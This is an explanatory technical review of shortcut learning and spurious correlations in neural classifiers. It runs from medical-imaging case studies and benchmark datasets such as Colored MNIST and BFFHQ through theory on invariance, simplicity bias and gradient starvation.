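# Spurious correlations, shortcut learning and information bottlenecks in neural classifiers

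## Background: how a classifier comes to rely on the wrong attribute

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to base their answers on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data. Researchers call the link between the two a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which can score well on pictures from a familiar source and fail on pictures from a new one. Proposed remedies include rebalancing the training data, limiting how much information about the input a network passes on, and splitting that information into a part to use and a part to ignore.

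A well-documented case comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on scans pooled from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems, but 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

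The likely explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data, where 34.2% of scans showed it, than in the NIH data, where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. The hospital is easy to recognise from the image, since a second network identified the right system for over 99.9% of the scans. The pneumonia model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when Zech and colleagues tested it within each hospital system separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

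None of this quite proves that the pneumonia model relied on the hospital to make its predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cautions that a model's internal features can encode the scanner or the hospital without the model relying on them. The Indiana data also included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is a rough estimate. An experiment by Zech and colleagues provides better evidence. They built training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rate was roughly ten times higher at one than at the other, the network's score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

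In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in a newer imaging technique, which fires laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound. Their four machines were all the same model, yet each left its own pattern of sensor noise and defects in the images. A network could tell two of the machines apart perfectly, even after the team had corrected the visible artefacts, and almost perfectly from patches covering about 1% of the image. The team then trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease on data in which they controlled how strongly machine and diagnosis were correlated. A classifier trained on correlated data did well while the correlation held, but its performance dropped sharply as the correlation weakened or reversed. The performance of a classifier trained on uncorrelated data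 stayed steady.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes the problem as still open in medical imaging and gives the example of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Classifiers for this condition have relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it, so they work best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

### Classifiers, representations and empirical risk minimisation

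A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural classifier computes this function in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable weights. The list that reaches the last layer is the network's learned *representation* of the input, and the last layer converts it into a probability for each label. The representation comes to contain whatever helps the last layer classify the training data, since nobody specifies what it should contain. In a pneumonia classifier, that may be the appearance of the lung tissue or a metal token that one hospital's staff place in the picture.

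Ordinary training sets the weights by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given $n$ training inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label.

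The loss formula rewards correct answers regardless of how the network reached them. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the misleading feature does not enter the optimisation, so relying on it does not raise the loss while the correlation holds. Because the loss is an average, rare exceptions also add little to it. If 99.5% of the training samples obey the correlation, a rule based on it alone misclassifies only one in two hundred. The right rule would do slightly better, but training often produces the rule based on the correlation anyway, mostly because it is easier to learn.

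### Why an ordinary test does not catch it

The usual check on a classifier is to shuffle the available data, set part of it aside, and measure accuracy on that part after training. Both parts then come from the same distribution, and statisticians call the test *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed). It catches a network that has memorised its training samples but not one that relies on a shortcut, because shuffling leaves the correlation in both parts. With the 99.5% correlation, the bad rule scores about 99.5% in both training and testing.

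In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. An i.i.d. test cannot show which rule the network learned. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but fell to random guessing when stars and moons appeared in other positions, so it had learned position. People firmly expect the rule to be shape, but nothing in the training data marked position as the wrong choice.

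The same holds for real data. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection so that every patient with an enlarged heart was imaged from one direction and every healthy patient from the other. Their classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on validation data that kept this link. When they swapped the directions, accuracy fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

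Sound classifiers behave similarly, though less uniformly. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained networks on clips where the target sound always occurred with a second sound, then tested them with and without the second sound. Average recall for applause fell from 0.943 to 0.868 when laughter was missing, and recall for the sound of liquid fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when a woman's speech was missing. Recall for dogs, which were paired with ticking clocks, did not change significantly. So a correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but measurement is needed to tell whether a given network uses it.

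Measuring how much a classifier relies on the wrong attribute requires data in which that attribute is not correlated with the label. Researchers can either collect different data or test the classifier within subgroups where the correlation cannot help it. The University of Warwick's March 2026 announcement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes a subgroup study of more than 8,000 patient samples. Some networks that predict a mutation in the BRAF gene from microscope images instead detect a different tumour feature that often occurs alongside it. Accuracy fell substantially within groups of patients who all shared such a confounding feature. For certain tasks, the networks' overall accuracy was just over 80%, compared with about 75% using only the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

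The worry is much older than these studies. Geirhos and colleagues connect it with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture, and with a legend about a military network that was supposed to detect tanks but had learned something incidental about the photographs. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, was an early landmark in computer vision. It showed that a classifier could guess which well-known image collection a picture came from far more often than chance. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues mainly contributed a shared name and definition for failures that different fields had been describing in their own terms.

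### The vocabulary

An *attribute* is a property that can vary from input to input, such as a digit's shape or colour. The *intrinsic attribute* is the one the label is meant to depend on. A *bias attribute* correlates with the label in the training data, but the label is not meant to depend on it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, give the example of bird photographs taken mostly against blue sky, where the wings are an intrinsic attribute and the sky is a bias attribute. The statistical link between the sky and the label "bird" is a *spurious correlation*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a bias attribute, such as the sky, so it works on the training distribution but fails where the correlation does not hold.

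Individual samples then fall into two groups. A bird in the sky is *bias-aligned*, because its background matches what the correlation predicts, and a bird on the ground is *bias-conflicting*. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines a dataset as biased if some attribute $a_b$ other than the label $y$ satisfies $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, meaning that knowing $a_b$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the label, and if a classifier could base a rule on $a_b$. Samples that this rule classifies correctly are aligned, and samples that it misclassifies are conflicting. This definition is stricter than everyday usage and would exclude Zech's X-rays, because knowing that a scan comes from Mount Sinai leaves the diagnosis very uncertain. The hospital was still informative enough to mislead the classifier.

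*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data is test data from a different distribution than the training data. The term covers any change, including new cameras and new kinds of object, but the changes that matter here are mostly those where the spurious correlation disappears or reverses.

Four neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with this one:

- Label noise means that some labels are wrong, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the original disease labels and their classifier failed all the same.
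- Data leakage means that information about the answer has slipped into the data through the way someone collected or labelled it; the border is blurry, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, a study of encrypted network traffic, count "data-leakage identifiers" as one type of shortcut feature.
- Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, often invisibly, to cause an error, while a shortcut fails on ordinary inputs that nobody has touched.
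- Social bias is unfair treatment of groups of people, which a shortcut can cause, but the "bias" in "bias attribute" is purely statistical and applies equally to the colour of a digit.

### Three datasets with a built-in correlation

Research on debiasing needs data in which the bias attribute is known and its strength is adjustable. Three such datasets recur in this literature.

Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gives each of the ten digits its own colour. The label is the digit, and a small share of the training images show a digit in some other colour. Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as planes, cats and trucks. The label is the object, and most images in each class have the same type of corruption, such as frost, Gaussian noise or pixelation.

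Biased FFHQ (BFFHQ) consists of photographs of faces. The label is age, either "young" (10 to 29) or "old" (40 to 59), and the bias attribute is gender. Most of the women are young and most of the men are old. The photographs are real, and Lee and colleagues, who use all three datasets, call BFFHQ a real-world dataset. But they created the correlation between age and gender by choosing which faces to include, so it is as artificial as the correlation in the coloured digits.

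The counts below come from *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Debiasing Global Workspace. The percentages are nominal.

| Dataset | Intrinsic attribute (label) | Bias attribute | Conflicting share in training | Aligned and conflicting images | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
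| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | 0.5% to 5% | 54,751 and 249 (at 0.5%); 52,551 and 2,449 (at 5%) | Unbiased |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of corruption | 0.5% to 5% | 44,832 and 228 (at 0.5%); 42,820 and 2,242 (at 5%) | Unbiased |
| BFFHQ | Age | Gender | 0.5% | 19,104 and 96 | Bias-conflicting |

An *unbiased* test set is one in which label and bias attribute are unrelated. Nam and colleagues build theirs with the same number of images for every combination of digit and colour. A *bias-conflicting* test set leaves out the aligned images. The difference matters more when there are fewer classes. With ten digits and ten colours, one image in ten is aligned, so a classifier that uses only colour scores 10% on the unbiased set. With two ages and two genders, half the images are aligned, and a classifier that uses only gender would score 50%. Lee and colleagues therefore test BFFHQ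 on bias-conflicting images, where the same classifier scores 0%.

Hong and colleagues report that a network trained by ERM with no countermeasure reaches 36.2% accuracy on unbiased Colored MNIST when 0.5% of its training images are conflicting, and 81.6% when 5% are. The lower figure is well above the 10% that colour alone would give, so the network has learned something about shape, but colour overrides it most of the time. Nam and colleagues' results for the same setting fit this interpretation. Their network scored 35.34% on the unbiased set and 28.15% on the conflicting images alone, almost exactly the gap expected if it classified every aligned image correctly.

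With 1% conflicting images in training, their network classified 50.34% of the unbiased test digits correctly. As a control, they trained it on data in which colour and digit were unrelated. It then classified 96.41% correctly, so it was able to learn the shapes.

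## What makes an attribute intrinsic rather than spurious

The intrinsic attribute, as defined above, is the one the label is meant to depend on. A network has no access to that intention, so researchers look for a statistical property that identifies the same attribute, usually stability across datasets. For example, a digit's shape predicts its label in every dataset, while the color blue may be correlated with 7 in one dataset and with 3 in another.

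### Stability across environments

An *environment* is a source of data with its own correlation between bias attribute and label, such as a single hospital. Write $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for an input and its label from environment $e$, and $\Phi$ for a function that extracts some feature from the input. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call the feature *invariant* if it helps to predict the label and

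$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)\big]$$

is the same in every environment, including those that the training data does not cover. For a label that is either 0 or 1, this expectation is just the probability of a 1. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the condition for the whole distribution of the label given the feature. A *spurious* feature also helps to predict the label in some environments, but its relationship to the label changes from one to another.

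*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler Colored MNIST with two classes and two colours. The label agrees with the digit's shape 75% of the time in every environment. It agrees with the colour 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour is the better predictor in both, but it is spurious because its reliability varies between environments. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A network trained by ERM scored 86.4% in training and 14.5% in the test, while a network given only the shapes scored 75.2% and 72.1%.

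Whether a feature is invariant therefore depends on the set of environments considered. With a single environment, every predictive feature counts as invariant. Invariance is also not quite the same as causation, although Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as the invariant features. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that most sciences call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, and gives the example of tides and light at night. Both follow the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not brighten the night. The correlation is still stable and could be useful for prediction, so it would count as invariant under the definition used here.

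### Fully and partially informative features

Invariant features may or may not contain everything that the input reveals about the label. Ahuja and colleagues call them *fully informative* if, in every environment,

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e),$$

where $\Phi^*$ extracts the invariant features. In words, once you know those features, the rest of the input tells you nothing more about the label. If this fails in some environment, the features are *partially informative*.

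The ten-colour Colored MNIST described earlier is fully informative, because the label is the digit. The two-colour version is only partially informative, because a quarter of the labels are in effect flipped at random and the colour is then matched to the flipped label, not to the digit. Colour therefore carries information about the flips that shape does not.

The distinction determines whether ignoring the bias attribute lowers a network's training accuracy. In the two-colour version it does, so ERM favours using colour. With fully informative features, colour adds nothing that shape does not already provide. Ahuja and colleagues think most human-labelled datasets are of this second kind, which makes it more puzzling that networks trained on them still take shortcuts.

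### The underspecification argument

Part of the explanation is that the training data may not determine which rule to learn. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, call a learning problem *underspecified* when several features would each allow 100% accuracy on the training set. Suppose Colored MNIST had no bias-conflicting images at all, so that every 7 was blue and no other digit was. The argument then goes as follows:

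1. The colour rule and the shape rule give the same answer for every training image, so they have the same training loss.
2. The learner gets no information about which rule is right except through the loss.
3. Any preference between the two rules must therefore come from an assumption, not from the data.

The first premise assumes a network large enough to learn either rule perfectly, which is realistic for digits. The second is compatible with real networks being more likely to learn some rules than others, because that bias is itself an assumption, even if nobody wrote it down. It comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm, and it would be the same if the engineer had wanted a colour classifier. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the problem has no solution without extra information about the task, and that papers claiming to solve it usually rely on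 something they don't state.

When 0.5% of the images are bias-conflicting, the shape rule fits the training data slightly better than the colour rule. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule misclassifies 249 of the 55,000 images, all of which the shape rule classifies correctly, so anyone who knows that the labels are correct can work out which rule is right. But a large network can also remove the errors by keeping the colour rule and memorising the 249 exceptions, which again gives 100% training accuracy. With the same share of conflicting images in Corrupted CIFAR-10, the ordinary network trained by Nam and colleagues classified 10.50% of the conflicting test images correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When they trained on data in which object and corruption were unrelated, accuracy on the unbiased test set was 80.00%.

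If labels can be wrong, even a large share of conflicting samples may not show which attribute is intrinsic. Lin and colleagues prove this with a second version of their two-colour example, in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour is now invariant and shape is spurious. But if someone pools equal amounts of data from the two environments without recording which image came from where, every combination of shape, colour and label is exactly as frequent as in the original example. Shape and colour point to different labels in almost a third of the images, yet these conflicts don't reveal which of the two is invariant. Lin and colleagues also prove a general theorem that pooled data of this kind always has an alternative explanation with different invariant features.

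They then trained networks on both versions. The figures below are accuracies on test sets where the spurious attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Uses environment labels | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

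*Learning from Failure*, by Nam and colleagues, trains with a biased helper network. EIIL uses a biased model to infer the environments. IRM looks for a representation on which one final classifier is the best choice in every environment. EIIL did well on the first version, where shape was the right attribute to use, but it also relied on shape in the second, where shape was the wrong one. Only IRM, which was given the environments, did well on both.

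### Why the right features are still not enough

Suppose a learner somehow knew which features were invariant. It could still fail on new data, for a different reason. Ahuja and colleagues study a linear model in which the label depends on which side of a plane the invariant features $Z_{\text{inv}}$ fall:

$$Y^e = \mathbb{1}\big[w^*_{\text{inv}}\cdot Z^e_{\text{inv}} \ge 0\big]\oplus N^e,\qquad X^e = S\big(Z^e_{\text{inv}}, Z^e_{\text{spu}}\big).$$

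Here $N^e$ is noise that flips the label with probability $q<\tfrac12$, and $S$ is an invertible matrix that mixes the invariant and spurious features into the observed input. The distributions of both kinds of feature can change arbitrarily between environments. Because the random flips are unpredictable, a classifier succeeds if its error is at most $q$ in every environment.

Their Theorem 2 shows that every deterministic algorithm fails when the invariant features in the training data are bounded and leave a gap around the plane. Whatever classifier the algorithm returns, its error exceeds $q$ in some possible environment.

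The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions, where the plane is a line. If two clouds of training points have an empty strip between them and the true boundary runs through it, a slightly tilted line that still passes between the clouds separates the points in the same way. Either line could have produced the data, and we could not tell which from more data drawn from the same clouds. A deterministic algorithm therefore returns the same classifier whichever line is the true boundary. But the two lines disagree about a wedge of space that contains no training points. If points from a new environment fall there, the classifier must be wrong for at least one of the two possible boundaries.

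Linear regression doesn't have this problem because its label is a number that changes as the point moves, so even points far from any boundary can be used to estimate the slope. With enough sufficiently varied environments, IRM provably finds the right predictor for linear regression, even if the test data lies outside the training range.

For classification, Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an assumption of *support overlap*, meaning that every value the invariant features take in a new environment also occurs in some training environment. How often each value occurs may still change. Deng and Jia show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that every linear rule that is optimal for the invariant features in training remains optimal in the new environment. This holds if no new points fall in the wedge. The benchmark datasets probably come close to satisfying support overlap, since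 their test digits, objects and faces come from the same collections as the training ones. The assumption is harder to satisfy when, for example, a cow is photographed from an unfamiliar angle.

Spurious features can cause errors even when the intrinsic feature fully determines the label. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, shape and colour each take the value 0 or 1, and the label equals the shape. A classifier that adds the shape value to half the colour value and predicts 1 when the total reaches 0.75 is right for all four combinations. But it still uses colour, so if a new environment contains a colour value of 2, it predicts 1 whatever the shape. Penalising information in the representation is one proposed way to remove this reliance on colour.

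### When the same attribute changes sides

Age is the intrinsic attribute in BFFHQ because of the chosen task, not because of anything about faces, and tasks are "always defined by humans", as Mucsányi and colleagues put it. The same training photographs could train a gender classifier, with age as the bias attribute. Renaming "young" to "woman" and "old" to "man" would leave the labels of all 19,104 aligned images correct, so the two tasks differ only in the labels of the 96 conflicting images.

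Swapping the task can still change how much harm the correlation does. When Nam and colleagues made colour the label and the digit the bias attribute, with 1% conflicting images, their network scored 99.97% on the unbiased test set, almost the same as after training on unbiased data. With the digit as the label, it had scored about 50%. They call a bias *malignant* if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and *benign* if it does not. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), three types of network trained on face photographs with perfectly correlated attributes generally relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The age correlation would therefore probably harm a BFFHQ gender classifier less than the gender correlation harms the age classifier, though this is a guess from a different set of photographs.

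If an animal in a photograph is too blurred to recognise, a person labelling the picture may notice green pasture and write "cow". The background is then real evidence about the label, and Ahuja and colleagues give this as a rare case in which human labelling makes the invariant features only partially informative. Whether a classifier should use the pasture depends on where it will work. The pasture would help on farms much like those in the training data, but it would mislead on photographs of cows on a beach. The label is also only a guess, so a classifier that reproduces it is marked correct even if the animal was a horse.

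### Shape against texture

The best-known test of which attribute networks use compares shape with texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image classifier. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The team used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images in 16 broad categories. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

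People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer, and the instructions did not mention shape or texture. Among the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

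Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. So the architecture could learn shape, but ordinary ImageNet training had not required it to. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

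Later work has questioned what the cue-conflict score measures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture also filled the background, which gave it more space than the shape, and that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised the networks' shape scores, although the shapes were the same. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

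Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. Smoothing away texture left a ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys local shape, left it with 28%, while people kept 76%. The team concludes that these networks rely mainly on local shape. Shuffling introduces artificial edges, however, as they acknowledge, and these may cause some of the drop. Removing cues also measures something different from the cue-conflict test, because a network can prefer texture when cues conflict and still need shape to classify an ordinary photograph. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses the cue-conflict test and therefore describes its result as a shift in preference, not as reduced reliance on texture.

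Shape isn't the right cue for every kind of image. Burgert and colleagues ran the same kind of test on networks for other domains and found that removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others did, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas. A preference for shape could itself be a shortcut there. But a network's reliance on a cue doesn't show that the cue is legitimate. A medical network that needs colour may be using the colour of diseased tissue, or it may be using something closer to the device signatures in the photoacoustic images described earlier.

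### What methods without bias labels assume

Many debiasing methods work without labels for the bias attribute, so they need another way to distinguish it from the intrinsic attribute. *Learning from Failure* assumes that the bias attribute is easier to learn. If so, the samples that are difficult for a deliberately biased network are mostly the bias-conflicting ones, and the training of a second network can emphasize them.

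Other methods, such as training on repainted photographs, assume a particular kind of bias, most often texture. Nam and colleagues point out that these methods require expert knowledge, since someone has to identify the bias before choosing a method.

A third assumption is that the bias attribute carries less information than the intrinsic one, so a network with limited capacity will learn the bias first. Methods that try to remove bias by penalising information need nearly the opposite, that the intrinsic attribute is the most compact feature that predicts the label well. Deng and Jia highlight the case where the spurious features suffice to predict the training labels and carry less information than the invariant ones.

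## Why training prefers the shortcut

In Colored MNIST with ten colours and 0.5% conflicting images, shape fits the training labels slightly better than colour does, yet the trained network relies mostly on colour. Nam and colleagues explain this by assuming that colour is easier to learn. Their explanation is plausible but vague, and it would be circular if "easier" only meant that the network picked it. Researchers have since tried to identify what makes a feature easy to learn, why learning one feature can keep a network from learning another, and how much data it takes to change the outcome.

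### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they generate artificial data. Each sample has a label $y$, either $-1$ or $+1$, and two hidden features, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$:

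$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s\\ z_c\end{bmatrix}\Big|\,y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s\\ y\mu_c\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\ \sigma_{sc}&1\end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The means set the predictivity. If $\mu_c$ is 1.28, the sign of $z_c$ matches the label 90% of the time, and if $\mu_s$ is 1.04, the sign of $z_s$ matches it 85% of the time. The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

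$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The amplification $\alpha$ controls availability. Multiplying a feature by 64 stretches its range in the input but adds no information about the label.

A good classifier would make some use of the shortcut, since both features are informative. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier:

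$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

The sums are over 900 test points on an even grid of feature values, and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's decision (0 or 1). Reliance is $+1$ for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature.

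When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With 64-fold amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right only 85% of the time. The optimal classifier for those values gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the amplified feature. Linear models had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias.

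Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They represented the two features as the colours of a circle and a square. They then trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to classify the images. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger one. When the circle had four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive. This may be why networks often rely on backgrounds, which tend to cover more of a photograph than the object does. The team tested this idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. Enlarging the bird, or removing colour or patches from the background, raised accuracy on images where the bird and background suggested different labels.

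They also have a theoretical explanation for the role of nonlinearity. A very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The architecture determines how similarity is measured. Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the resulting classifier is to a small rescaling of each feature. In a two-layer linear network, it is equally sensitive to both. In a ReLU network, whose hidden units set negative values to zero, the sensitivities $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ satisfy

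$$|\zeta_1|>|\zeta_2|\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \alpha_1\mu_1>\alpha_2\mu_2.$$

A feature can therefore make up for low predictivity with high availability. By this criterion, the 85% shortcut overtakes the 90% core feature once its amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. The formula gives the direction of the preference but not its size, and its derivation relies on several approximations, including that variation within each class is very small.

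### A stable order among equally good cues

In these experiments, the researchers set availability as a number, but nobody knows the corresponding number for the colour or shape of a real object. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, whose results on faces came up earlier, also studied networks trained on simple drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. It then tested the networks on drawings where the four cues varied independently, to see which cue they had learned.

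Three quite different architectures relied on colour consistently across ten random initialisations. Two used only colour, while the third, a ResNet-20, also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer correlated with the label, the networks relied on size instead.

The team estimated the complexity of each cue by looking for the smallest ResNet-20 that could memorise its labels with under 1% error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, although four cues are not many to base a general rule on.

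A second experiment suggests that colour rules are also easier to find through training. The team disturbed the weights of networks that each used a particular cue, then retrained them. Networks that used colour returned to it even after a large disturbance, while those that used another cue drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. Colour rules therefore seem to take up more of the weight space explored during training. Stability did not match complexity perfectly, since shape was more stable than size.

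### How learning one feature blocks another

After a network learns the easy feature, it often doesn't learn the others. *Gradient starvation* is one explanation. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed it into a broader theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

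The effect comes from the cross-entropy loss. For a label $y$ of $\pm1$ and a network output $\hat y$, the loss on one sample is $\log(1+e^{-y\hat y})$, and the sample's influence on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{y\hat y}}.$$

At the start of training, when the output is near 0, this factor is 0.5. Once colour alone has pushed $y\hat y$ up to 5 for an image, the factor is 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of its initial value. The image's shape is still just as informative, but the image now contributes very little to learning it. Images whose colour conflicts with their label keep their influence, but in the hardest version of Colored MNIST they are only one in two hundred.

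Pezeshki and colleagues give each feature $i$ a strength $s_i$ and write $z_j^*$ for the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

which means that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They prove that this happens in a very wide network with two classes and two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability, so it doesn't tell us which of the two is responsible.

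In one toy example, shifting the training points slightly made the two classes separable by a straight line. The network then stopped using the vertical coordinate and relied only on the horizontal one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

A stronger test used the two-colour version of Colored MNIST. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, so that $y\hat y$ stays small and the samples keep their influence. Accuracy on the test set, where the colour correlation was reversed, rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. Both colour-trained networks still classified by colour when images contained only colour, so the penalised network had learned shape as well as colour, as the theory predicts. However, they tuned the penalty using the test environment. Colour was also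 the better predictor in training, so the ordinary network's preference for it would make sense even without gradient starvation.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules, and shows how completely this bias can favor the simpler feature. It measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The boundary needs one piece if the classes lie on opposite sides of a single point, and four if they alternate in five bands along a line.

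"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" reports experiments on data with one simple feature and many banded ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label. Randomising every banded feature didn't change the trained networks' predictions, while randomising the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance, even when there were 249 banded features. On pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

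In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it was right 95% of the time, while each banded feature was still right every time. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that they had memorised most of the exceptions. When the team removed the simple feature, the networks scored 100%, so they were able to learn the banded features. Samples that contradict the shortcut therefore don't necessarily teach a network the better rule, even when they make up several per cent of the data.

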